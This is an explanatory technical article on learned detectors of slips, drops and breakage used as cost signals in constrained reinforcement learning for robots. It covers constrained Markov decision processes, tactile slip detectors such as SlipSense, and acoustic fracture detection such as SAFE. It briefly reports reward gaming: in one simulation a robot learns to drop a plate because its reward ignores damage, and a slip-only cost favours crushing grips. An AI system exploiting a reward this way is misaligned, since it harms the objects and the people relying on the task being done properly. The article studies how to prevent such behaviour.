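# Learned detectors of drops, spills and breakage as cost signals for training robots

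## What a damage detector is for in robot training

A learned damage detector is a program, trained on examples, that takes a robot's sensor data and reports whether the robot has dropped, spilled or broken something. The data may come from touch sensors in the fingers, a microphone or a camera. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, which usually measures only whether the task got done. If the robot is also supposed to avoid breaking the crockery, the algorithm needs a second number that goes up when something breaks. In a simulator, a few lines of code can compute that number from the simulated forces and positions. In a real kitchen, a program can't read those forces and positions directly, so a detector has to recognize the damage event, meaning a physical mishap with a time and a place,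 from its traces in the sensor data.

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of training without a damage signal. A simulated robot arm starts out holding a plate above a counter and has to place it on a target region. The reward at each step is the negative of the distance to the goal, with a large bonus for reaching it. With that reward alone, the robot learned to drop the plate. This is a reasonable solution under this reward, because dropping the plate closes the distance quickly and no term depends on the plate's condition when it lands.

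Success scores also miss rough handling by policies that nobody trained to take such shortcuts. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-scored simulated runs of 24 vision-language-action (VLA) policies, robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its rules forbid, among other things, contact forces above 200 newtons and pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres. On a set of kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule. Many of these rules can be broken without damaging anything (a salt shaker survives a 6-millimetre nudge), so the figures are a poor measure of how much would have broken. A small trial on a real arm recorded events more closely related to damage. Of the 26 runs that ended with the package in the box, four included an early drop or a slip, in which the object slides against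 the fingers holding it, yet all four were counted as successes.

### Reward, cost and a budget

The usual remedy keeps the second number apart from the reward. This cost signal tells the learner how much harm a step or an episode did, an episode being one attempt at a task from start to finish. Training then becomes a constrained Markov decision process, a formulation that Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, credit to Altman (1999). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken in it. "Constrained" means that the algorithm looks for the behaviour with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays at or below a set budget. In symbols:

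$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the robot picks action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Each step has a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes, and $d$ is the budget. If each broken object adds 1 to the cost and we ignore the discount, a budget of 0.05 allows, on average, one breakage in twenty episodes.

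Constrained reinforcement learning, as people practise it on large policies, mostly goes through a multiplier $\lambda$. This is an adjustable weight on cost. The policy trains on $r - \lambda c$, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm corrects the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

where $J_C$ is the average cost in the batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives conditions, such as convexity, under which solving the weighted problem also solves the constrained one. Neural-network policies come with no such guarantee.

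Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA policy this way in *SafeVLA*. The multiplier λ starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.035. The budget is 2.32, which is 20% of 11.60, the cost at which a policy trained for task reward alone had settled. If the first batch also averages 11.60, it is 9.28 over budget, and the multiplier rises by 0.035 × 9.28 = 0.325, from 0.001 to 0.326. In their version, reward is weighted by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so this one update raises cost from 0.1% of the training signal to about a quarter. If a later batch averages 1.85, the policy is 0.47 under budget and the multiplier falls to about 0.31.

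A fixed penalty leaves out the second formula, so $\lambda$ stays at the value an engineer picked. *SafeDojo* (2026), a later system of the same family, argues that the outcome then depends on a hand-picked weight, and that a run with enough reward can stay attractive even though it exceeds the budget. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the moving multiplier reached a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same cost limit.

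Tayal and Nambi object that the multiplier tends to oscillate and that it enforces the limit only on average. The second objection matters a good deal for breakage, because a robot that smashes ten glasses in one episode and none in the next 199 exactly meets a budget of 0.05 broken glasses per episode.

### Where SafeVLA's costs came from

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on simulated household tasks in which the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence. Its cumulative cost was 83.58% lower on average than that of the same starting model fine-tuned for task reward alone, and its success rate was 3.85% higher. So the method works on a large policy, at least when the cost is correct. Here it was correct by construction, because rules computed it from the simulator's state and added 1 for each violation.

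One of those rules relies on a test that nobody can run in a real kitchen. It is meant to catch a robot that upsets something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table. The code gives every object in the scene a tiny push, runs the physics for a few frames, lists the objects that moved, and puts everything back where it was. If the robot's action also disturbed an object on that list, the step gets a cost of 1.

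The rules also had little to do with breakage. In one breakdown, the comparison policy had a cost of 12.01 per episode. Disturbing collections of fragile items contributed 0.25 of that, and upsetting precarious objects contributed 0.22. Nearly all the rest came from bumping into things in corners or just out of view. Both small categories fell after constrained training, to 0.025 and 0.055, which is encouraging, but the multiplier was responding almost entirely to collisions. Zhang and colleagues moved a trained policy to a physical two-armed robot, but they still name the reliance on simulation for training and evaluation as a primary limitation.

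*SafeDojo* replaces the hand-written rule with a learned predictor of contact between robot and obstacle. Its examples of contact still came from the simulator, which provided 750 recordings with a collision and 750 without for each group of tasks. The demonstrations from the real robot were all collision-free.

### What an exact damage signal buys

Balaji and colleagues asked how much a robot gains if the signal does measure damage. Their DamageSim, a plug-in for two existing simulators, gives the robot and every object a health score that starts at 100 and falls towards 0. An object made of several rigid parts has the score of its most damaged part. At each time step, the plug-in calculates the mechanical, thermal and fluid damage to each part and subtracts it from that part's score.

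The mechanical rule runs as follows. The plug-in splits the contact forces on a part into those along the direction in which the part is accelerating (a knock or a landing) and those across it (squeezing or pressing), and adds the two up with a weight for each. Damage is then

$$\text{damage} = \text{scale} \times \max(\text{load} - \text{threshold},\, 0)$$

A wineglass has a threshold of 15 and a scale of 100. A load of 15 does nothing to it, 15.5 takes half its health, and 16 destroys it. A plate, with a threshold of 50 and a scale of 10, survives loads up to 60. Liquid damage works the same way. A laptop tolerates contact with 20 simulated water particles and loses 5 points for each additional particle at every step. The user sets these parameters by hand. The simulator applies its rule without error, but the rule only approximates how glass and electronics fail.

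Such a score makes it easy to distinguish finishing a task from finishing it without damage. GR00T, a VLA policy from NVIDIA that Balaji and colleagues ran without further training, opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damage in 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, and without damage in 8%. The damage anticipated for doors and knobs is mostly strain on the appliance or the arm, so a different threshold for damage would change these figures. However, the gaps are large enough that thresholds are unlikely to explain them entirely.

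In three reinforcement-learning experiments, Balaji and colleagues multiplied damage by a weight and subtracted the result from the task reward. They counted a completed task as safe if every object's health stayed above 95.

- In the first, a robot shelved a cereal box among bottles and glasses. The underlying policy stayed frozen, and training changed only the random starting noise from which it generates movements. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33%.
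- In the second, a robot moved a cup of water near electronics. It had learned from 50 human demonstrations, half of them unsafe, and completed the task every time but safely only 20% of the time. After 30,000 further steps with the damage penalty, safe completion was 100%.
- The third was the plate, learned from scratch over 100,000 steps. Task reward alone gave almost no safe completions. With the penalty the rate was over 80%.

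All three used a fixed penalty. Balaji and colleagues write out the constrained version in an appendix, with accumulated damage as the cost, but these experiments did not test it. The evidence for the multiplier and the evidence for a damage signal therefore come from separate lines of work. Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025) add to the evidence for a damage signal in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Penalizing simulated stress reduced the stress on fragile objects by 36.5% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the resulting policy could pick up real tofu.

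Balaji and colleagues also tested two policies on a real robot arm, which had to shelve a cereal box and pour water. Both policies had been trained in simulation by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. One had learned only from demonstrations that people recorded without any display of object health. The other's training data excluded every episode in which any object's health fell below 95. Over 10 trials per task, the filtered policy completed the task safely in 13 of 20 trials (65%) and behaved unsafely in 3 (15%). The other policy completed the task safely in 1 trial (5%) and behaved unsafely in 15 (75%). The difference is large even for so few trials.

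But a real wineglass has no health score, so people judged by eye whether a bottle had toppled or water had reached the laptop. Fan and colleagues had to do the same on their real arm, where one of them labelled each of 40 episodes from video. The arm had no calibrated force sensing, so they could not use their force rules. A person can watch 40 episodes in an afternoon, but the plate experiment needed a damage value at each of 100,000 steps, which is too many to label by hand. Learned detectors are meant to supply those values.

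### Misses, false alarms and rare events

Unlike the simulator's rule, a detector makes mistakes, of two kinds. A miss is a real damage event that it does not report. A false alarm is a report of damage where there was none. Take an invented detector and 1,000 episodes, in 20 of which the robot really broke or spilled something:

| | Damage happened | No damage |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports damage | 18 | 49 (false alarms) |
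| Detector reports nothing | 2 (misses) | 931 |

The base rate, which is how often damage really occurs, is 20 in 1,000 episodes, or 2%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of damaging episodes that the detector reports, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless episodes that it reports as damage, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of reports that are right, is only 18 of 67, or 27%, because harmless episodes outnumber damaging ones 49 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces more false reports than true ones.

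Precision depends on both the detector and the base rate of damage. If a clumsier robot does damage in 200 episodes out of 1,000, the same detector reports 180 real events and 40 false ones, a precision of 82%. Precision measured on a test set that is half breakages is therefore a poor guide to precision on a robot that breaks something once a week. Precision also falls as successful training makes damage rarer, even if the detector doesn't change. A cost signal built from the table above would average 0.067 events per episode when the true rate is 0.020, so the robot would appear to exceed any budget between those two rates while actually meeting it.

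Plain accuracy is misleading here. The detector in the table is right in 94.9% of episodes, while a detector that never reports damage is right in 98%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, ranks them correctly. The detector in the table scores 0.925, and the one that never reports damage scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

The unit behind any published figure also matters. Many detectors judge a window, which is a short stretch of data such as half a second. A 30-second episode has 60 half-second windows. If each harmless window has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the chances are independent, about 45% of harmless episodes will contain at least one false alarm.

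### Judging a recording and watching live

Much of the research on robot failures concerns live monitoring, which is harder in one respect because the monitor has to tell failures from successes early. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a runtime monitor as a function that takes the observations and actions so far and returns a score for how far they depart from a normal, successful run. The monitor fires when the score first crosses a threshold. It also has to add little delay, since a reflex that tightens the grip on a sliding cup, for example, has to act before the cup leaves the hand. In *ReAP* (2026), the policy takes about 67 milliseconds to choose its next movements, and the monitor adds 14.

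A training cost is needed only before the algorithm next updates the policy, so the detector can process the finished recording slowly. It can use what came after the event, such as a spreading puddle or a cup that rolled out of view and turns up on the floor ten seconds later. It can also compare the first image with the last, or run a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images and may be far too slow for a reflex. Because the label is produced after the event, it can't be used to prevent that damage.

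Hindsight helps even in work on live monitors. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that decides at each step from the data so far. But to train it, the researchers had to mark where each failed episode began to go wrong. One of the two moments they use is the last time the robot drops the object, which nobody can identify until the episode is over.

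A finished recording does not by itself show which movement caused the damage. A verdict of "something broke" covers hundreds of steps, most of them harmless. Zhang and colleagues put the cost on the final step of the flagged stretch and list better ways of assigning it as future work. Tayal and Nambi start from a single safe-or-unsafe label per episode, copy it to every frame, and use a VLM's scores to work out which frames the label fits. A detector that can also give the time of the event leaves the learner with much less to infer.

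## Detecting slip through touch sensors

Many drops begin with the object sliding in the robot's grip, so a detector that catches the slide can also show when the failure began. Sensors in the fingers can detect the slide from a shift in the pressure pattern, vibration caused by friction, or the stretching of a soft fingertip. But slip is not itself damage, so even a very good slip detector may provide a poor cost signal.

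### What happens at the fingertip

A two-fingered gripper holds a cup by friction. Each finger presses on the cup with a normal force $f_n$, at right angles to the surface, while the cup's weight pulls along the surface with a shear force $f_t$. Under Coulomb's law of friction, the contact holds as long as

$$f_t \le \mu f_n$$

where $\mu$, the coefficient of friction, depends on the two materials. A 200-gram cup weighs about 2 newtons, so each finger carries 1 newton of shear. If $\mu$ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2 newtons, and with any less the cup slides.

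To predict slip from this inequality, a robot needs precise measurements of both forces and the friction coefficient. Robots often lack these, according to *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation*, a review by Xiang, Wang and Yuan (2026). Most detectors therefore look for traces of the sliding itself.

Sliding usually starts in one part of the contact while the rest still sticks. This is called incipient slip, and it becomes gross slip once the whole contact is moving. *A Neuromorphic Incipient Slip Detection System using Papillae Morphology* (2025) shows the sequence on an artificial skin covered in small bumps. The bumps at the edge of the contact moved first and the movement spread inwards, as it does in human skin. A camera inside the skin recorded almost no activity before the slip and very little once all the bumps were sliding steadily. A steady slide can therefore look much like a firm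 grip, and a simple threshold on activity is a bad way to time either kind of slip.

Claims that a detector catches incipient slip deserve some caution. *Friction-Scaled Vibrotactile Feedback for Real-Time Slip Detection in Manipulation* (2025) points out that few studies verify when their detector fires relative to gross slip. The timing matters a good deal for a reflex that has to tighten the grip in time, but less for a training cost signal, because an object in incipient slip has barely moved.

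### Which sensors register which sign

A camera-based gel is a soft pad, often with a pattern of dots, that a small camera films from behind. *HapTile* (2026) describes a gripper with one of these gels on each finger. Software finds the dots at the start of each movement, tracks how far they shift, and combines the shifts into one score for stretching and possible slip. Gels give fine spatial detail, but this camera takes only 30 images a second, so an object sliding at 18 millimetres per second travels 0.6 millimetres between images. Gels can also need a firm grip. In *FORTE*, Shang, Seo and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which detecting the slip of a crayon box and a sponge required a grip of 50 newtons, far too much for an egg.

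A pressure array is a grid of small elements that usually measure only the normal force. The pressure pattern moves across the grid as the object slides, but it also changes when the gripper tightens. An accelerometer measures vibration thousands of times a second and responds quickly to friction, but also to motors and knocks. A magnetic skin contains magnetized particles above a few magnetic-field sensors, and because stretching the skin changes the field, it registers shear directly. Nearby steel objects can disturb the field, which could be a problem around saucepans. *SAFE* (2026) uses microphones to detect slip and fracture together.

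### SlipSense, step by step

*SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines a pressure array with an accelerometer because the two tend to fail in different situations. The array has 32 by 32 positions and takes 240 readings a second, while the accelerometer takes 8,000. Every 4.2 milliseconds the system packs one pressure image and about 33 accelerometer readings per axis into a frame.

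Each kind of data goes through its own encoder, a neural network that condenses raw readings into a list of 128 numbers. The pressure encoder is a small image network. For the accelerometer, the program removes everything below 10 hertz to filter out gravity and slow gripper movements. It then converts the last 16 milliseconds into a spectrogram, which shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency, and merges the three axes so that the direction of the slip doesn't matter. The spectrogram encoder was previously trained on audio. If several fingers have sensors, the system keeps the largest value across the fingers at each of the 128 positions, so the same model works with any number of fingers.

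The next stage, cross-attention, weights one stream of data by its relevance to another. It relates the current pressure pattern to the recent vibration, and the current vibration to the recent pressure. A burst of vibration while the pressure pattern shifts is good evidence of slip, whereas the same burst with nothing in the gripper probably comes from the motor. A last layer takes in 60 frames, or a quarter of a second, and classifies the newest frame as no contact, contact without slip, or slip.

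The labels came from a motorized test stand, which held one end of an object while the gripper held the other. The gripper was on a separate table so that the stand's vibrations would not reach the sensors. In each recording, the stand lowered the object, the gripper closed, and a person varied the grip. The stand then pulled the object upwards at a set speed between 2 and 18 millimetres per second and stopped, and the gripper opened. None of the objects stretched, so the distance the stand moved equalled the distance the object slid through the fingers. Slip was defined as starting once the stand had moved 0.07 millimetres, safely above its measuring resolution of 0.02 millimetres.

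This method needs no human judgement about when a slip began, and the labels don't depend on the touch sensors they are meant to train. However, the published detection delays start only once the object has moved 0.07 millimetres. At 2 millimetres per second, the delay from the first movement is at least 35 milliseconds longer.

The dataset has 1.4 million frames from 37 objects, mainly cables, connectors, tools and samples of material. Jian and colleagues trained on 28 of the objects and held back nine. They report macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number for each of the three answers and then averages the three. On new recordings of the training objects it was 96.7%. The comparison with a single sensor is as follows:

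| Sensor data used | False-alarm rate, training objects | False-alarm rate, new objects | Macro F1, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure array only | 7.5% | 8.4% | 81.9% |
| Accelerometer only | 2.1% | 3.2% | 81.3% |
| Both | 1.3% | 1.6% | 95.8% |

The false-alarm rate here is per frame, and the mix of frames lowers it. The gripper was touching nothing in 57.6% of all frames, and only 18.8% showed contact without slip. If every false alarm came from frames with contact but no slip, the rate during a steady hold would be 6% to 8%. The real figure is probably lower, since some of the errors come from vibration in an empty gripper, but it matters because a robot in training spends much of its time holding things.

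The detector caught 76% of slips within 20.8 milliseconds of the mark, or 23.1 milliseconds including computation. Most of the long delays came at 2 millimetres per second. The longest delay was 106 frames, or about 440 milliseconds, which is still soon enough for a cost signal.

A harder test used a different robot hand and new sensor units, without retraining the detector. When the hand pinched new objects with two fingers, macro F1 was 94.4% and the false-alarm rate was 1.1%. With three fingers, macro F1 was 87.2% and the false-alarm rate was 3.1%. These results were partly due to randomly masking parts of the vibration data during training and rescaling the rest. Without that step, the two-finger false-alarm rate was 11.3%.

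### A hundred trials without a false alarm

Jian and colleagues also ran the detector live on that hand. Four people pulled on 10 new objects, 100 times in all, and the hand tightened whenever the detector reported slip. The detector caught the slip in all 100 trials without a false alarm, and the hand kept hold of the object in 95. These results seem hard to reconcile with the frame error rates. At 1.14%, the lower of the two rates for that hand, the detector would misclassify about 2.7 frames every second. If these errors occurred at random, only 6% of one-second stretches would have none.

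The explanation is probably that the errors bunch together and that errors are counted differently in the two tests. On the test stand, an alarm that starts three frames before the 0.07-millimetre mark, or continues for ten frames after the stand stops, adds that many false frames. In a live trial, the same alarm is a correct detection. Every live trial also contained a real slip, because somebody was pulling on the object, so the 100 trials are good evidence of sensitivity but can't provide a false-alarm rate per episode. Scaling up the false-alarm rate per frame won't provide one either if the errors bunch together.

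The more serious gap for training is movement, because a robot learning a task moves its arm almost constantly. In the main recordings the gripper sat on a table, and Jian and colleagues say they have not yet measured slip detection during active manipulation. Their training data included a few recordings of free movement without slip, and the detector gave no false alarms when a person held the gripper by hand. This is encouraging, but it was a much smaller test.

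### Other detectors and their tests

*AnySkin* (Bhirangi, Pattabiraman et al., 2024) used a magnetic skin and a much simpler procedure. A robot gripped an object that a person was holding and lifted it slowly for one second. It lifted each of 40 everyday objects six times, with a different grip each time, and a person then labeled each lift from video as slip or no slip. A network trained on 30 of the objects correctly classified about 92% of lifts with the other 10, or roughly 55 out of 60. The accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms. The network used only about seven readings a second, too few to capture friction vibration, so it presumably relied on the slower stretching of the skin.

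Users could also replace the skin quickly, in 12 seconds on average. This is useful because Xiang and colleagues list worn sensors among the obstacles to reinforcement learning on real robots, because touch sensors are fragile and degrade with repeated contact.

The test by Shang and colleagues is closer to how a training cost would be used, because it covered whole lifts, and in about half of them the object did not slip. Their soft fingers contain air channels, and sensors measure the air pressure 2,000 times a second. A hand-written algorithm, with no learned model, reports slip when pressure fluctuations between 10 and 50 hertz become sharply stronger. The researchers set its threshold using an apple and a jam jar, then lifted 31 kinds of object ten times each. By their counts, the object slipped in 145 of the 310 lifts, and the algorithm detected 122 of these (84%) with no false alarms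 in the other 165 lifts.

No false alarms in 165 lifts is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. At that rate, about half of all slip reports would be false if slips happened in only 2% of episodes. The lifts were also slow and straight, with little else to shake the fingers.

The algorithm failed on all ten lifts of a hard-boiled egg and all ten of a Pocky biscuit box. Both objects were so smooth against these fingers that they slid continuously from the start, and the pressure fluctuations never jumped. More data of the same kind might not help with these slides, because they barely show up in this signal. In the other three misses, a raw egg or an apple rolled out of the side of the grip.

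*FORTH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a false-alarm rate can depend on the sensor. One version of its detector needs no examples of slip. It records the ratio of shear to normal force during ordinary handling, and reports slip when the ratio is more than three standard deviations above its usual value for two readings in a row. In 1,920 simulated episodes, it never reported slip before the simulated slip began. On recordings from real sensors, the false-alarm rate before slip began was 2.4% to 3.1%, depending on which quantity the detector used.

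*Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (Ayral, Aloui and Grossard, 2026) reports an average delay of 20.4 milliseconds in detecting slip. The sensor is a thin film that produces a voltage when its strain changes, and it is sampled 10,000 times a second. A motor pulled the object, and the motor's position readings gave the true moment of slip. The average comes from running the detector on recordings of 20 trials. In the live prototype, the delay was between 100 and 400 milliseconds because the data was sent in chunks.

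The detector's delay in recognizing the end of a slip matters more for a cost signal. It averaged 127 milliseconds and varied widely. If the cost is the time spent slipping, this delay would overstate it by roughly a quarter, since the slips in these trials lasted about half a second.

### The case for slip as a cost

A policy can learn more from slips than from drops alone, because slips are more frequent and happen while the grip is failing. *TAC-LOCO* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to hold an object in its gripper while a varying force pulled on the object. The reward penalized the object's speed relative to the gripper and its displacement in the grip. With both penalties removed, the policy had to learn mainly from episodes ending after a drop, and it did worse. An episode ends the same way whether a gradual slip or a sudden arm movement caused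 the drop.

The slip signal in that experiment was the simulator's exact velocity, so it had none of the errors described above. But there is some evidence that this kind of learning works on real robots. *Tracing Energy Flow* (2025) used reinforcement learning to adjust grip force based on touch and reduce slippage, and tested the result on hardware with two unfamiliar objects and three kinds of motion. Xiang and colleagues also describe a page-turning robot whose reward came from touch signals.

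### Slips without damage, and damage without slip

Most slips cause no harm. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, the gripper tightened a little each time the algorithm reported slip. Of the 122 lifts with a reported slip, their counts imply that 121 ended with the object safely in the air. The exception was a Pringles can that fell after several correct reports. In nearly all of the failed lifts, the algorithm missed the slip. Lifts with a reported slip rarely failed partly because the report made the gripper tighten, and without that reflex the robot would have dropped many more objects. But any policy that is good at recovering from slips will produce the same pattern, so penalizing it for every slip would mean penalizing successful lifts.

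Some slips are part of the task. Xiang and colleagues describe robots that deliberately let an object slide to reposition it in the hand, and *Deformable In-Hand Slip-Aware Tactile Sensor with Integrated Velocity Sensing* (2026) presents a sensor that measures the speed of such slides. When a robot pivots a knife in its grip, sets a cup down slightly too low, or hands a plate to somebody who pulls on it, the object moves against the fingers without anything being wrong. To exempt these cases, the cost would need to depend on what the robot is trying to do, which may not be clear from touch data alone.

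Other drops have no slip phase. The simulated robot that learned to drop its plate could do so just by opening its fingers. The SlipSense recordings all end with the gripper opening, and that step is labeled harmless, so the detector has learned not to report slip when the fingers open. A fingertip sensor also won't detect a glass that the robot's elbow pushes off the counter.

The detector's "no contact" output may be more useful here. If it switches from holding to no contact while the hand is well above any surface, the robot has very probably dropped something. This check would take little compute, since the robot's joint angles already give the hand's height. It would still need to be tested separately, because the published scores are for slip.

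### Squeezing harder

A cost on slip alone has a worse problem, which is that it trains the policy to squeeze harder and sets no limit on grip force. By the friction inequality, the cup in the earlier example stays put at both 2.1 and 20 newtons per finger, so the slip cost is zero in both cases. But the tighter grip is less likely to slip if the arm jerks or the cup is wet, so training favours it.

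Hu and colleagues trained a robot with a full reward that penalized slip, displacement and excessive grip force, and the trained policy held the object with 13.11 newtons on average. When they removed only the force penalty, the average rose to 24.76 newtons and the success rate stayed the same. A researcher looking only at drops and slips would have seen no difference between the two policies. When they kept the force penalty and removed the other two, the average was 25.74 newtons, so the robot needed both kinds of penalty to learn a gentle hold.

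Shang and colleagues compared their controller with one that simply closed the gripper all the way. Full closure lifted everyday objects such as cans and jars in every attempt, while their controller lifted them in 85% of attempts. However, full closure also broke the surface of eight of the 14 fragile objects and permanently deformed three more, including the blueberries and marshmallows. If the cans and jars were the only training objects, a slip cost would favour full closure despite the damage it does to fragile objects.

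Li and colleagues make a related objection to how researchers score slip detectors. A detector can have a high detection rate, a short delay and few false alarms while the robot still applies the wrong force. In their simulation, a reflex that kept tightening the grip by 3 newtons per second reached 22.43 newtons and crushed a hollow box that had begun to deform permanently at 2.8 newtons. A controller with limited corrections held the same box with at most 0.77 newtons. The 29-fold difference mostly reflects the reflex's preset cap of 22 newtons, but the objection does not depend on that difference.

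The obvious remedy is to add a cost for excessive force, but that requires accurate force measurements. Hu and colleagues rescaled their touch readings so that the policy would transfer from the simulator to a real robot, so it can respond to relative changes in contact but can't enforce an exact force limit. The air-channel fingers measure force more accurately, with an average error of about 0.2 newtons between 0 and 8 newtons. Someone still has to choose a limit that suits the object, because a force that is safe for a full jar will crush a raspberry.

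## Detecting breakage and impacts through sound and vibration

When a robot squeezes an egg too hard, a sensor can record the sound of the shell cracking even though nothing has slipped. A microphone may also pick up events away from the fingertips, such as a glass that the robot's elbow knocks off the counter. The main difficulty is that kitchens are full of harmless noises that sound like breakage, and the robot makes many of them itself.

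### What a fracture sounds like

As a crack opens, it sends elastic waves into the material and the surrounding air. According to *Resonant properties of finite cracks and their acoustic emission spectra* (2018), the waves in the air are sometimes strong enough to hear. The sound comes in short broadband bursts, which contain many frequencies at once, whereas a motor's hum contains only a few.

An ordinary knock is also short and broadband, and it starts abruptly and dies away quickly, much like the first crack of a breaking glass. The clearer difference comes afterwards. *Auditory Events*, a University College Dublin page that discusses a 1984 study by Warren and Verbrugge, describes breaking as a brief loud sound followed by the sounds of many pieces, each breaking or bouncing in its own time. An intact object that bounces makes a single series of impacts that come closer and closer together.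 A detector that can use the second of sound after the impact therefore has much more evidence, which favours judging recordings after the event. The extra sound won't help with an egg that cracks in the gripper or a plate that cracks without falling apart, since no pieces scatter.

Some of the sound is also too high-pitched for ordinary audio equipment to record. *Crack growth in heterogeneous brittle solids* (2018) reports frequencies of 40 to 130 kilohertz from cracks in a polymer that served as artificial rock. Equipment that takes 48,000 samples a second can record only up to 24 kilohertz. This may not matter much for eggs and glasses, which break audibly, but a hairline crack in a thick plate could be easy to miss.

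### Microphones in the room and sensors on the gripper

A microphone in the room or on the robot's head records airborne sound. It can pick up sounds from objects the robot never touched, but it also picks up the radio, the dishwasher and the neighbours. A contact sensor on the gripper records vibrations that travel through solid material. Many contact sensors are piezoelectric, meaning they produce a voltage when bent or squeezed.

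In *Hearing Touch*, Mejia, Dean and colleagues (2024) put four piezoelectric microphones on a gripper. They note that such sensors take 32,000 to 48,000 readings a second, compared with 30 to 400 for gel and magnetic touch sensors. Vibrations also travel through whatever the gripper is holding, so the microphones can register a spoon scraping the edge of a bowl. But they need a solid path to the event, so a gripper in mid-air will pick up very little of the crash when a glass it has dropped breaks.

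An ordinary clip-on microphone can work as a contact sensor. *MicCheck* (Oh, Inui and colleagues, 2025) fitted one into a gripper with its foam pad facing the object. A small neural network classified one-second windows of audio by which of nine things the pad was touching, if any, with 92.9% accuracy. It never confused contact with no contact. The accuracy figure is probably optimistic, because windows from the same long recording could end up in both the training and the test data, and the researchers picked the version of the network that scored best on the test windows. When a robot used the microphone to sort objects, ambient and motor noise caused some of its mistakes.

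A sensor on the gripper reduces noise from the room but not from the robot. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) notes that brief sounds during manipulation tend to come when the robot is making a lot of mechanical noise. It also notes that many policies carry out a chunk of movements before they take in new data, so a robot that listens live can miss a short sound in between. A training cost avoids missing sounds this way as long as the robot records continuously and the detector processes the recording later.

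### From a recording to a label

Most sound detectors cut the recording into windows and turn each window into a spectrogram or a list of summary numbers called features, such as the loudness, the average frequency and how suddenly the sound begins. A classifier then converts these into a score for each possible answer, and the detector reports breakage if the breakage score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also causes more false alarms.

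Window length involves a similar trade-off. A very short window can cut off the clatter of fragments that distinguishes a smashed glass from a knock, while a very long one may contain several unrelated noises and gives only a rough time for the event.

### SAFE, from the films to the verdict

*SAFE* is the most direct attempt so far to detect both slip and fracture by sound. It uses two thin piezoelectric films, one on the inner and one on the outer surface of a soft finger that bends around what it grips. An amplifier boosts their signals, and two USB audio interfaces sample them 48,000 times a second. These parts cost about $84, while a commercial gel sensor costs $510. The system also reads the current and position of the gripper's motor.

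Every verdict covers half a second, because the fractures in the training data had a median length of 495 milliseconds. For each window, the program calculates 79 features:

- 33 from each film, of which 21 describe the mix of frequencies and 12 describe the shape of the signal over time, such as its peak and how fast it rises and fades.
- 5 that compare the two films, such as the ratio of their peaks.
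- 8 from the motor, including the average current and how far the gripper has closed.

The classifier consists of boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The classifier outputs scores for normal, slip and fracture that add up to 1. The program reports fracture if the fracture score is at least 0.5, otherwise slip if the slip score is at least 0.5, and otherwise normal.

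To record fractures, the researchers held the arm still and slowly increased the gripper's current until an eggshell or a potato chip broke, or until the motor reached its limit. A program flagged every stretch of sound with more than 1.5 times the recording's median energy, and a person used 240-frames-per-second video to label each flagged stretch as fracture or normal. The researchers recorded slips separately, as the arm lifted a soap bottle, a paper cup or a water bottle by about 15 centimetres. The final dataset has 1,499 windows from 252 grasps.

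The researchers tested the classifier on grasps that it had not seen. They trained it on 251 grasps, tested it on the windows from the remaining one, and repeated this until every grasp had served as the test. This prevents two windows from the same cracking egg from ending up on both sides of the split. The results were as follows:

| What happened | Called normal | Called slip | Called fracture |
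|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (1,062 windows) | 992 | 9 | 61 |
| Slip (144 windows) | 12 | 131 | 1 |
| Fracture (293 windows) | 28 | 2 | 263 |

The classifier detected 263 of 293 fracture windows, a sensitivity of 0.898. It labeled 325 windows as fracture in total, so its precision was 0.809. A simpler rule based on peaks in the sound had a fracture precision of only 0.478, so loudness alone is a poor indicator of fracture, even in a quiet laboratory.

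### How far to trust those figures

The most important number in the table for training is the 61 false alarms, which are 5.7% of normal windows. At that rate, a harmless 30-second episode of 60 windows would produce between three and four false alarms on average. The rate on a working robot could be lower, because many of the normal windows contain the gripper closing or touching something, while an episode also has quiet stretches. It could also be higher, because the arm stood still in the recordings that supplied most of the normal windows. Fractures made up about a fifth of the test data, so precision would be far lower on a robot that rarely breaks anything.

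The sensitivity of 0.898 is the share of fairly loud fractures that the classifier catches. The program first discarded everything below its energy limit, so the person labelling the data never received the quiet cracks.

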